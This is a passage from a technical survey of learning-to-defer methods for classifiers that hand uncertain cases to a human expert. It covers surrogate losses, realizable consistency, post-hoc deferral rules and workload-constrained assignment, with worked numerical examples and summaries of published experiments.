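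The effect on coverage depends on how one sets the threshold. When Xia and colleagues allowed an error rate of only 1% on accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed models accepted almost none. A deferral system with the same limit would send nearly every case to the expert. If it instead had to keep a fixed share of cases, its coverage would look normal, but it would get more of those cases wrong. In learning to defer, the smoothing acts only on examples the expert gets wrong, so the size of the effect may differ. Xia and colleagues largely undid the damage by normalising the scores after training.

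## When a perfect division of labour exists and the loss misses it

Minimising a consistent loss within a limited model class can produce a system that makes mistakes, even when deferring to the expert carries no penalty, data is unlimited and some model in the class would make none. Realizable consistency guarantees that if the class contains a system with zero target loss, minimising the surrogate within that class finds one. Neither guarantee implies the other. Consistency covers every task but assumes an unlimited model, whereas realizable consistency applies to limited models only on tasks where one of them could be perfect.

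### A classifier that should give up on one group

Suppose a clinic has one test result per patient, x, which is 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Patients with a result of 2 are ill and the rest are healthy. The expert is always right about the 3s and always wrong about the others. Each score must be a straight line in x. A linear classifier that tells the 1s from the 2s has to call the 3s ill as well, but this does no harm if the expert sees them. One perfect system uses scores of 0 for "healthy", 2x − 3 for "ill" and 5x − 11 for deferral:

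| Test result | Healthy | Ill | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 | Healthy |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Ill |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Defer |

The cross-entropy surrogate penalises this system because the surrogate's label term also applies to deferred inputs. At x = 3, the label "healthy" has probability 0.013, so the label term, $-\log p_y$, is 4.3. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the decisions unchanged but raises that term to 40.

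We can work out what training does instead. The defer line can be steep enough to have no effect at 1 and 2 and still take any value s at 3. If u is the "ill" score minus the "healthy" score at x = 3, then choosing the best s gives

$$\min_{s}\big[\,2\log(1+e^{u}+e^{s})-s\,\big]=\log(1+e^{u})+\log 4 .$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary logistic loss for a healthy patient, so the surrogate trains the classifier as if there were no expert. If the patients at three evenly spaced points are healthy, ill and healthy, in that order, the best-fitting line is flat. It gives everyone a one-third chance of being ill, so the classifier calls everyone healthy. The system correctly hands over the 3s but misdiagnoses every ill patient. Its average loss is 1.10, while every error-free system has a loss above 1.15.

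The one-vs-all loss fails in the same way. Its defer score learns perfectly that the expert is right about the 3s. But the "healthy" and "ill" scores must each fit all three groups, and their best lines are flat too. (The clinic and its numbers are an illustration, not a published result.)

The flawed system defers the same third of patients as the perfect one, so its error lies entirely in the classifier and is neither under-deferral nor over-deferral. Sending the ill patients to the expert would not help, because the expert is wrong about them.

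Mozannar and colleagues proved the failure for cross-entropy with a different example. Four regions hold 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 25% of the data, the first and third share a label, and each score can be high in only one region. The expert is right only in the first region. The perfect system defers there and makes the shared label's score high in the third region. But the cross-entropy loss is lower if that score is high in the first region, which holds three times as much data, and the classifier is left to guess in the third. Calculating from their formulas, the perfect system's loss is never below 1.22, while the flawed system's falls towards 0.69. Their proof covers only cross-entropy, and their evidence against one-vs-all comes from experiments.

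Some newer guarantees, called H-consistency bounds, take the model class into account, but they don't solve this problem. They limit the excess target loss using the excess surrogate loss plus a gap. The gap is the difference between the best average surrogate loss in the class and what a model could reach by choosing its scores separately at each input. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that this gap may remain even when a perfect system exists. In the clinic, the gap is 0.64. With the constant that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives for cross-entropy, the bound allows an error rate of up to 1.6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

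### A loss that accepts either answer

Mozannar and colleagues' remedy in 2023 was a loss they called RealizableSurrogate:

$$\ell_{RS} = -2\log_2\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big).$$

If the expert is wrong, the realizable surrogate is ordinary cross-entropy, apart from the scale. If the expert is right, the cross-entropy surrogate adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the label and of deferral, so both probabilities need to be high. The realizable surrogate takes the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, so only one of them needs to be high.

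The sum is the chance that the system would get the right answer if it chose an action at random, using its softmax outputs as the probabilities. The mixture-of-experts loss starts from a similar random system but scores the classifier and the expert separately.

In the clinic example, the perfect system gives the two acceptable actions at x = 3 a combined probability of 0.73. Scaling up the scores brings this probability, and those of the correct labels at x = 1 and x = 2, as close to 1 as we like, so the system's loss approaches zero.

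The general proof uses the same scaling. If the system predicts a wrong label when the expert is right, that label must have outscored both acceptable actions, so together they have at most two thirds of the probability and the loss is at least 1.17. If the expert is wrong, any mistake has a loss of at least 2. The average loss is therefore never below the error rate. Scaling up a perfect system's scores drives its loss to zero. The minimiser's loss can be no higher, so its error rate must also be zero. The proof requires that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, which holds for linear models and common neural networks.

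The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor local minimum. Non-convexity is hard to avoid, because a convex loss with the same guarantee would contradict the hardness result for linear pairs. Mozannar and colleagues still found that gradient descent reached zero training error on linear tasks with a perfect solution.

The classifier may also be poor on the inputs it defers, which matters if the expert becomes unavailable. To reduce this problem, Mozannar and colleagues mix in ordinary cross-entropy over the labels, with weight 1 − α. (This α is not the one in Mozannar and Sontag's loss.) The mixture loses the realizable guarantee, so they retune the deferral threshold on validation data. With a small α, the system behaves much like one that defers whenever its classifier lacks confidence, and as α approaches 1 it adapts more to the expert's strengths.

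### Minimising the errors directly

For linear models, Mozannar and colleagues also avoid a surrogate. They minimise the training errors with a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

With two labels, each training example i has a variable $r_i$ that is 1 if the system defers and a variable $t_i$ that is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's mistake counts only if the system keeps the example, which would normally require the product $t_i(1-r_i)$. Products are not linear, but for zeros and ones this one equals the larger of 0 and $t_i-r_i$. A third variable, $\phi_i$, can therefore replace it:

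$$\text{minimise}\;\sum_i \big(\phi_i + r_i\,\mathbb{1}\{m_i\neq y_i\}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\;\;\phi_i\ge 0 .$$

Further linear constraints tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the side of each linear boundary the example falls on. This assumes that no example lies within a small margin of either boundary.

The method works even if no perfect pair exists, and a single extra constraint can cap the deferral rate or equalise error rates between two demographic groups. But it needs two integer variables per example, and the running time grows with the training set. It can also overfit because it minimises the target loss on the training data, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend careful regularisation.

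### How much the new loss helped

The 2023 experiments compared the realizable surrogate, including its α mixture, with older methods. The table gives selected system accuracies in per cent. The last column shows a baseline that trains only the classifier and defers when the classifier's confidence is low.

| Task | Realizable surrogate | Cross-entropy | One-vs-all | Mixture of experts | Confidence threshold |
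|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 88.2 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10, expert knows five classes | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, noisiest images | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 75.6 |

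The first row fits the theory well. The two consistent losses miss a nearly perfect system that the realizable surrogate finds. The mixture-of-experts loss, which is also realizable-consistent, does even better, but it falls behind almost everything else when no perfect pair exists, so realizable consistency is not enough to make a loss useful.

On real data the advantage is much smaller, and thresholding the classifier's confidence does about as well on hate speech and the noisiest images. This is expected, because a system that never makes a mistake probably doesn't exist for these tasks.

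In another synthetic test, where no perfect pair existed, the exact method had the lowest error. The best possible error was 7.5%. With 1,000 training examples, the exact method reached 11.2%, the realizable surrogate 17.8%, and cross-entropy, the best of the older methods, 21.4%.

Mozannar and colleagues published coverage only as curves. The methods often did best at intermediate coverage, but the best level differed between methods. On two of the chest X-ray conditions, the model trained with the realizable surrogate deferred every case to the human readers. This was probably right rather than extreme over-deferral, because none of the methods produced a team that beat the readers.

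### The open question and a family of losses

Mozannar and colleagues could not prove or disprove that their new loss was also consistent. An inconsistent loss might give the wrong rule on tasks without a perfect system, however flexible the model. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong showed in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the loss has both properties when asking the expert is free.

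They began by rewriting the target loss. Let κ be the full cost of deferring an example, including any price, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss on that example is then

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{not the right label}\}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{neither the right label nor deferral}\}.$$

Naming the right label costs 0, naming a wrong one costs κ + (1 − κ) = 1, and deferring costs κ, as it should. Replacing each indicator with a smooth function Ψ of the matching probability gives a whole family of surrogates:

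$$\ell_\Psi=\kappa\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-\kappa)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp).$$

With no added penalty for deferring and Ψ(t) = −log t, this is the realizable surrogate up to a constant factor. Other choices are Ψ(t) = (1 − t^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and the linear function Ψ(t) = 1 − t, where q = 1.

Every member is realizable-consistent if Ψ never increases, Ψ(2/3) > 0, and Ψ(t) approaches 0 as t approaches 1. As before, the model class must allow scaling. The value 2/3 comes from the same argument about a wrong label outscoring two acceptable actions, and the rest of the proof is the same.

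Consistency needed a new proof. When the search covers all functions and deferring carries no extra cost, the excess target loss of the logarithmic version is at most √(2δ), where δ is the excess surrogate loss. For the version with exponent q, the bound is √(2(K + 1)^q δ), which weakens as the number of labels K grows. For the linear version, the bound is (K + 1)δ, and it holds for any cost of deferral, including an extra cost.

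A price can make the logarithmic version defer too rarely even with perfect training. Suppose the expert is always right, the price is c, and an input has two equally likely labels. If each label has probability p, the average loss is −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = c. That leaves 1 − 2c for deferral, so the system defers only if c is below one third, though deferring is right for any c below one half. At c = 0.4, for example, the labels have 0.4 each and deferral has 0.2. The system keeps the input and loses 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. At that price it never defers on any two-label input, although it should whenever the top label is less than 60% likely. More data would not help. (This is a calculation from the formula, not a published result.)

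The straight-line version avoids this. It simplifies to $1-p_y-(1-\kappa)p_\perp$, which is the average target loss of a system that samples its action from the softmax outputs. Minimizing it puts all the probability on the action with the lowest target loss. When Mao and colleagues added a range of penalties for deferring on the hate speech data, the systems deferred fewer inputs as the penalty rose, and the straight-line version was more accurate than the realizable surrogate.

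Their main experiments included no penalty for deferring. The table gives system accuracy and coverage as percentages, averaged over three runs. COMPASS is a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

| Surrogate | Hate speech | COMPASS | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.6 / 44.6 | 66.3 / 55.2 | 96.3 / 64.3 |
| One-vs-all | 92.2 / 58.6 | 66.3 / 53.3 | 96.3 / 67.9 |
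| Realizable surrogate | 91.8 / 54.8 | 66.0 / 69.5 | 96.6 / 66.6 |
| New family, q = 0.7 | 92.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 55.7 | 96.8 / 76.8 |
| New family, q = 1 | 92.0 / 53.3 | 66.8 / 54.8 | 96.6 / 77.4 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the losses. On COMPASS, with about 200 test cases, the best and worst differ by less than two cases per run. Coverage differs more. On CIFAR-10H, models trained with the new losses classified about 77% of the images themselves, compared with 64% for cross-entropy, at nearly the same accuracy. Because deferring carried no penalty, this gap alone doesn't show that the cross-entropy models defer too often, though even a small penalty would favour the new losses.

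### Early leaders in training

Both guarantees describe the minimum of the loss. The form that lets these losses accept either answer also changes how training gets there. When the expert is right, let S be the combined probability of the label and deferral, $p_y+p_\perp$. For Ψ(t) = −log t, one step of gradient descent raises the score of either accepted option i in proportion to

$$p_i\,\frac{1-S}{S}.$$

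When the label has probability 0.6 and deferral has 0.1, the pushes are 0.257 and 0.043. The label's push is six times as large, so its lead grows. Under the cross-entropy surrogate, the push on each accepted option is 1 − 2p, which is −0.2 for the label and +0.8 for deferral, so the two move towards a tie.

If training can move the scores on this example freely and in small steps, the label's lead over deferral keeps growing. The quantity $e^{-g_y}-e^{-g_\perp}$ stays constant, so from this start the label's score rises without limit while the defer score can rise by only log(6/5), or about 0.18. If deferral had started at 0.6 and the label at 0.1, the defer score would have risen without limit instead.

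This does no harm on the example itself, where both answers are right, but it can affect new inputs. If the classifier learns the training labels quickly, the correct label scores highest on almost every training example, and training does little to raise the defer score even where the expert is right. On new inputs, where the classifier is weaker, the defer score may still be too low for the system to defer, and in the extreme case it never does. Cross-entropy has a constant deferral term that protects against this, which these losses lack.

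The opposite outcome is at least as plausible. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, an expert who is right 55% of the time, and a network that starts with equal scores. Before the network can tell the images apart, the average push on the scores is +0.18 for deferral and −0.018 for each label, so deferral gets the highest score. Once deferral has a probability of 0.9 and the right label has 0.02, an example the expert gets right pushes the label's score up by only 0.0017. The classifier barely learns from such examples, and the system may end up always deferring.

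The expert's mistakes can break the lead, but how well they do so depends on Ψ. With the right label still at 0.02, a mistake by the expert pushes the label up by 0.98 under the logarithmic version and by only 0.02 under the straight line. The logarithmic version should therefore recover from an early lead for deferral unless the expert is almost never wrong, while the straight-line version could stay stuck for a long time. (All of this is derived from the formulas, and real networks share weights between examples, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.)

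The closest published evidence points towards too much deferral. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* tests a straight-line loss extended to several experts and proves that its push on each accepted option is also proportional to that option's current probability. On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data, the system deferred every input. It also deferred far too often on CIFAR-10, where it scored 70.3% with 8, 16 or 32 experts, while an ordinary classifier alone scored about 91%. The system's own classifier was right on about 11% of images, compared with 10% for guessing.

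These results only partly support the early-leader argument. The paper attributes the problem to a different weakness: the total push on the accepted options is S(1 − S), which is small when S is close to zero. Having several experts also favours deferral at the start of training, because each correct expert begins with its own share of the probability, while the right label has only one share.

With a single expert, neither collapse has appeared in the published results. Mao and colleagues' straight-line systems kept between 53% and 77% of inputs. But they and Mozannar and colleagues both saved the model from the epoch with the best system accuracy on validation data, which could hide a later collapse. The 2024 study also used pretrained networks for two of its three real tasks, so the classifier also started with an advantage. A direct test would start some runs with a high defer score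 and others with a low one, then compare their final coverage.

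## Setting the deferral rule after the classifier is trained

When a surrogate loss trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, a fault in one can harm the other. Post-hoc deferral avoids this by training the classifier first and setting the rule afterwards. Any penalty for deferring to the expert then applies only in the second step, so it cannot weaken the classifier. In *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (2022), Narasimhan and colleagues traced underfitting to this penalty and proposed two post-hoc methods.

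### Estimating once and applying the price later

The first method, threshold correction, needs two estimates at each input: the class probabilities, $\hat\eta_k(x)$, and the expert's chance of being wrong, $\hat\varepsilon(x)$. The system defers when

$$1-\max_k\hat\eta_k(x)\;\ge\;\hat\varepsilon(x)+c .$$

The left side is the expected loss from keeping the input, and the right side is the expected loss from asking the expert. Suppose the top label has probability 0.7 and the expert is wrong 10% of the time. Keeping the input has an expected loss of 0.3. At c = 0.1, asking has an expected loss of 0.2, so the system defers. At c = 0.25, that loss rises to 0.35, so the system keeps the input. Neither estimate depends on c, so the designers can train once and then use any value of c.

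Both main surrogates can supply these estimates if training leaves the price at zero, but each has a weak side. Cross-entropy estimates the expert's accuracy badly, and one-vs-all can estimate the class probabilities badly when there are many classes. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore took one half from each:

$$-\log p_y+\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\phi(-g_\perp),$$

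where the softmax covers only the K labels. One network produces all the scores from shared features, so the classifier and the estimate of the expert still train together. Only the price waits until later.

Errors in the estimates carry over into the decisions. The paper proves that the system's target loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k|\eta_k(x)-\hat\eta_k(x)|\Big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|\varepsilon(x)-\hat\varepsilon(x)|\big],$$

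where ε(x) is the expert's true chance of error. If the errors in the class probabilities add up to 0.1 on an average input, the estimate of the expert is off by 0.05, and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.21. That is a worst case, and it is the same whether the estimates are too high or too low.

The direction of miscalibration does matter for deferral. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.85 to a label that is right 70% of the time, the expected loss from keeping the input appears to be only 0.15, and at c = 0.1 the system keeps an input that it should defer. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way, so correcting the threshold without further calibration probably tends to cause under-deferral. Overestimating the expert's accuracy tends to cause over-deferral.

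### Training a rule against a frozen classifier

The second method, rejector training, skips the probabilities and learns directly where the classifier's errors cost more than asking. The first stage trains a classifier with one of the surrogates at zero price. The second stage freezes the class scores and trains only the defer score. Let r(x) now be the defer score minus the highest class score, so that the system defers when r(x) is positive. The loss is

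$$\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\phi(r(x))+(\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}+c)\,\phi(-r(x)).$$

Classifier mistakes push r up, while expert mistakes and the price push it down. With the logistic loss, the sigmoid of the best r(x) is the classifier's expected loss divided by the sum of the classifier's and the expert's expected losses, where the expert's loss includes the price. The system defers when this ratio exceeds one half. In the example above, the ratio is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 at c = 0.1 and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46 at c = 0.25, so the system still defers at the first price and not at the second. But the defer score must be retrained for each new price.

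The guarantee for this method has two parts. Write err for the classifier's error rate over all inputs, and Δ for the amount by which the rule's surrogate loss exceeds the lowest value any rule could reach with the same classifier. Then

$$L(\hat h,\hat r)-\min L\;\le\;\psi(\Delta)+\mathrm{err}(\hat h)-\min_h \mathrm{err}(h),$$

where ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0. A well-trained rule makes the first term small. No amount of work on the rule reduces the rest, which comes from the classifier.

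Narasimhan and colleagues first tested both methods on synthetic points from two hidden groups, one of which forms concentric circles that a straight line cannot separate. The classifier was linear, while the expert used squares and products of the coordinates and was trained only on the circles. Over 250 trials, with deferral penalties from 0 to 0.5, rejector training matched or beat both surrogates at most deferral rates. Threshold correction did worse than rejector training because a linear model cannot estimate class probabilities reliably on such data.

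The ranking changed on images, where the experts were networks trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 or the dog classes of ImageNet. Both methods beat the surrogates at most deferral rates, especially low ones, and threshold correction was slightly ahead. The results are curves of accuracy against deferral rate, which don't show whether a gain came from a better classifier or a better choice of inputs to defer. Since the surrogates' classifiers underfit when a high penalty for deferring makes deferral rare, much of the gain at low deferral rates probably came from the classifier.

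### How a retrained rule can stop deferring

Rejector training can collapse in the same way as the older mixture-of-experts loss, because it also measures the value of deferring by the classifier's errors on training data. If the classifier has memorised those data, the first term of the loss is zero on every example. The remaining term, $(\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}+c)\,\phi(-r(x))$, can only push $r$ down, towards not deferring. Every example has this effect if the deferral penalty $c$ is positive, but if $c$ is zero, only the examples the expert gets wrong do.

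This can happen even if the classifier doesn't memorise all its training data. For the 40 hard cases in the invented example, the classifier is right on 60% of new cases and the expert on 85%, with c = 0. On new cases, the best sigmoid is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15) = 0.73, so the rule defers them. If the classifier is wrong on only 5% of the hard cases it trained on, the best sigmoid on those cases is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25, so the rule defers none of them. It would start to defer them only if the classifier's training error on the group exceeded 15%. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not a published result. The CIFAR-100 experiments of 2022 probably avoided this problem, because a network with eight layers misclassifies many of its training images.

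Threshold correction degrades less than rejector training when the classifier memorises its training data. Memorising makes the classifier overconfident, which tends to cause under-deferral, but the estimate of the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on the classifier's errors, so it is still available when those errors disappear. Correcting the classifier's confidence also requires only held-out labels, whereas training a rejector requires held-out cases with both a label and an expert's answer.

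### What held-out data costs

Held-out data can again show where deferring would help, but the expert has to answer every held-out case. In the invented example, if the classifier and expert make mistakes independently, exactly one of them is right on about 26 of every 100 cases. On the other 74, both are right or both are wrong, so if deferring carries no penalty, the expert's answers to those cases don't help decide when to defer.

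*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al., 2023) gives a bound that suggests how many answers a learned rule might need. It applies to rules trained on n held-out cases to predict the +1, −1 and 0 scores described earlier. If the chosen family of rules contains the best one, the bound on the excess target loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many answers. Actual rules may need far fewer, because this bound, too, describes a worst case.

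Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, studied a related problem that involves no expert. They froze an image classifier and trained a second network to predict when the classifier would be wrong. A classifier that fits its training data leaves few errors to learn from, but training the second network on a held-out 10% of the data generally made it worse. A small held-out set also contains few errors. For example, a classifier that is 97% accurate makes only about 150 mistakes on 5,000 images. They instead trained the second network on the original training set to predict the probability the classifier gives the true label. This probability can differ between two images that the classifier gets right, although complete memorisation would remove those differences too.

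Training can also use fewer expert answers per example. A rule that chooses among several experts is normally trained with every expert's answer on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead picks one expert at random for each labelled example, then asks that expert with a probability that depends on how much the rules still under consideration disagree about the expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the estimated loss unbiased. The resulting systems matched the accuracy of standard training with under 40% of the queries, but the comparison does not show that they defer better.

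### When a learned rule beats plain confidence

The simplest post-hoc rule defers when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no training and no expert answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied when a learned rule does better, using cascades in which a small model defers to a larger one. They prove that the confidence threshold is optimal at every deferral rate if the classifier's accuracy and its advantage over the expert rank inputs in the same order. This holds, for example, when the expert is equally reliable on all inputs.

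A confidence threshold fails when the expert is a specialist. Suppose the classifier is right 60% of the time on a dog photograph and 50% on a truck, while the expert is right 95% of the time on the dog and 10% on the truck. The threshold defers the truck first. If it is set to defer only one of the two, its deferral rate is correct, but it over-defers on trucks and under-defers on dogs.

The experiments tested this situation and two others. The learned rules were small networks trained on held-out data, with only the classifier's output probabilities as input.

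- A specialist expert. The small model trained on all of ImageNet and the large one on its 119 dog classes plus a fraction of everything else. With all the other images included, the learned rules gained little. As the fraction fell to 4% and then 2%, they gained more, particularly at low deferral rates.
- Noisy labels. Both models trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels on up to 25 classes. A confidence threshold wastes deferrals on these images, where the larger model also guesses. The learned rules gave up on them and spent the deferrals elsewhere.
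- A change between training and use. Some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test set was balanced. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the rule trained on the +1, −1 and 0 scores learned to send those cases on.

A learned rule adds nothing if the classifier's and the expert's probabilities both match the true ones, or if the expert's errors can't be predicted from the input. In the second case, the best estimate of the expert's accuracy on any input is its average accuracy, so the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. A learned rule can also overfit its held-out set, as one did in the same study. These limits are consistent with the 2022 experiments, in which threshold correction and rejector training only matched or slightly outperformed a confidence threshold when the expert network had trained on every class.

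These experts were all neural networks. People are also often better on some inputs than others, which should favour learned rules. But on two of the 2023 tasks with human answers, a confidence threshold did about as well as the best deferral losses, perhaps because those people's errors were hard to predict from the input.

### Changing the rate without retraining

A deferral rate that suits a well-staffed week may be too high the next. Soen and colleagues (May 2026) designed a post-hoc loss whose scores allow a new rate without retraining. They weight each held-out case once by how well the classifier did and once by how well the expert did. If $\ell_h$ and $\ell_m$ are the two losses on a case, the weights are $e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}$ and $e^{-\ell_m/\gamma}$, where a smaller γ penalises mistakes more heavily. A scoring model s then learns to tell the two weighted versions of the data apart,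 by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\,\lambda_{+}(s(x))+e^{-\ell_m/\gamma}\,\lambda_{-}(s(x))\big],$$

where $\lambda_+$ is small when s is high and $\lambda_-$ is small when s is low. This amounts to estimating the ratio of the average weights at each input, known as a density ratio. The system defers when the ratio is below a threshold.

If a mistake has a loss of 1 and γ = 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one 0.135. On the hard cases of the invented example, the average weight is 0.654 for the classifier and 0.870 for the expert, a ratio of 0.75. On the easy cases, the ratio is 1.05. Deferring when the ratio is below 1 therefore defers exactly the hard cases, which is correct when deferring carries no penalty.

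Moving the threshold changes the rate at once, but it need not follow the optimal rule at other prices. For the earlier pair of scans, on which the expert's advantage is 25 and 23 points, the ratios are 0.784 and 0.746. A radiologist with time for only one would therefore get the second scan instead of the first. Soen and colleagues do prove consistency for this loss at any chosen price, but a positive price needs a different γ for the classifier and the expert, and the guarantee applies only at the matching threshold. Changing γ means retraining. (The worked figures are illustrations, not results from the paper.)

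The density-ratio method performed well across a range of deferral rates. The tests used CIFAR-100 and two sets of small medical images, one of skin lesions and one of tissue samples. The conditions were clean data, noisy labels, rare classes and a specialist expert. On clean data, the post-hoc methods performed similarly. In the other conditions, the density-ratio losses came first or second. A confidence threshold and an earlier two-stage surrogate both did extremely badly on skin lesions with a specialist expert. The rule trained on +1, −1 and 0 scores beat the density-ratio losses in that test and on CIFAR-100 with rare classes, but failed on tissue samples with a specialist, possibly because it overfit. The experts were again larger networks. The curves compare systems at equal deferral rates, so they are evidence that the method chose better cases to defer, but not that it corrected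 a rate that was too low.

### Fixing how many cases each expert receives

A penalty on deferral discourages it but doesn't limit how many cases each expert receives. A team has limited hours, and if one member is the best at everything, an unconstrained rule sends that person every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a limit on each expert's cases when the system is in use. One model estimates the label, and another estimates whether a given expert would be right on a given case. A constraint solver then assigns a whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of right answers within everyone's limits. Training needs one expert's answer per case rather than every expert's, which is closer to the records a working team keeps. Changing the limits for a holiday or a sick day requires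 no retraining.

They tested the method on alerts about fraudulent bank-account applications, with nine simulated analysts. The classifier and each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, so about 90% went to the analysts whatever the method. In a typical scenario, where a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.057, the average cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for a one-vs-all method and 3.4 for the new method.

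The new method was no better than random assignment (0.79 against 0.80) in one of the six scenarios, the one with the lowest penalty for false alarms and the lowest alert rate. There, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would. The workload limits still held, because the solver enforces them however good or bad the estimates are.

Other methods build the limit into training. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) adds a penalty that holds the system to a target coverage. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues built workload limits into a method that also handles missing expert answers. Training with the limit lets the classifier adapt to the planned workload, but changing that workload may require retraining.

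A fixed deferral rate rules out never-defer collapse, but it does not ensure that the right cases go to the expert. Suppose a density-ratio rule is trained on cases the classifier has memorised. The classifier's weight is 1 on all of them, so the rule ranks cases by the expert's accuracy alone. In the invented example, the expert is slightly more accurate on the easy cases, so a rule set to defer 40% sends 40 easy cases to the expert and does worse than never deferring.

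A quota can also defer the wrong number of cases when the ranking is perfect. If a batch contains 60 hard cases instead of 40, a quota of 40 leaves 20 hard cases with the classifier, and the system gets 84 right instead of 89. That is under-deferral if the experts had time to spare. If a batch contains only ten hard cases, the same quota sends 30 easy ones to an expert who is less accurate on them than the classifier, which is over-deferral. Treating the quota as a maximum avoids the second error but not the first. A fixed threshold would adapt to both batches, but it would make the experts' workload unpredictable.

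### What separate training gives up

*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, contrasts this staged approach with joint learning. The argument for joint learning is that a classifier trained alone uses its limited capacity on every input, including those the expert handles well, so it cannot specialise in those the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag pointed out in 2020 that the best classifier for the system need not be the one with the fewest errors overall.

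In the clinic with three test results, a linear classifier trained alone calls everyone healthy, so it is already right about the patients with result 3, the only ones the expert gets right. Deferral cannot correct any of its mistakes, so if deferring carries any penalty, the best rule for this classifier is never to defer. This system misdiagnoses one third of the patients, while the best joint system makes no mistakes. The staged rule does not under-defer when judged with the classifier fixed, but the system as a whole asks the expert too rarely.

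*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie et al., 2022) bounds the loss from staged training for problems with two labels. Let d be the VC dimension of the classifier's model class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For any model classes, there is a data distribution and an expert for which the staged system's error rate exceeds the joint system's by at least 1/(d + 1), even with unlimited training data. For linear classifiers of one test result, d = 2, and the clinic's gap of one third matches the bound. With ten features, the bound is one twelfth. For well-chosen classes, the gap is at most the VC dimension of the deferral rule's class divided by d, so staged training loses little when the classifier is flexible and the deferral rule is simple.

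According to the same paper, staged training has an advantage when expert answers are scarce. Joint training uses only the cases that an expert has answered, while a separate classifier can use every labelled case. With 100,000 labels and 2,000 expert answers, the part of the error bound that comes from the classifier's complexity would typically be about seven times smaller with staged training. This comparison assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier, in which case specialising is less useful.

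Alves and colleagues also object to joint training on the practical ground that experts are sometimes unavailable. In the invented example, the specialised classifier, which is right on only 30% of the hard cases, gets 69 of 100 cases right when it works alone, while the general one gets 81. Whether that drop in accuracy outweighs the benefit of specialising depends on how reliably the expert is available. The 2023 comparison suggests that specialising helps most when the classifier is small and the expert's strengths are sharply uneven. The best joint loss beat a confidence threshold by almost five points with a three-layer network and an expert who knew five CIFAR-10 classes, but by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10H.

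Rejector training can combine the two approaches, since its first stage can train the classifier and deferral rule jointly, with no penalty for deferring. But only that stage can improve the classifier, and in the clinic example, the classifier trained jointly with the cross-entropy surrogate also labels every patient healthy. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) offers two-stage losses with guarantees for limited classes of deferral rules. These losses also start from a fixed classifier, and if that is the clinic's all-healthy classifier, no deferral rule can make the system error-free.

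### The repairs compared

Most studies of these repairs measured the accuracy or target loss of the whole system. Few compared the trained rule with the best rule for the same classifier, so a better result does not always mean better deferral. In the table, "full data" means that every training case has both a label and the expert's answer.

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Data needed | Evidence that deferral improved |
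|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all and asymmetric softmax (Verma and Nalisnick; Cao and colleagues) | Wrong estimates of the expert's accuracy | Full data | Better calibration. Asymmetric softmax deferred less than cross-entropy on five of six selected tasks, with similar or lower error on most |
| Early stopping by system accuracy (Mozannar and Sontag) | Deferral that fades as the classifier memorises | Full data and a validation set with expert answers | Would have avoided the late collapse of some mixture-of-experts systems. Made no difference in the main experiments |
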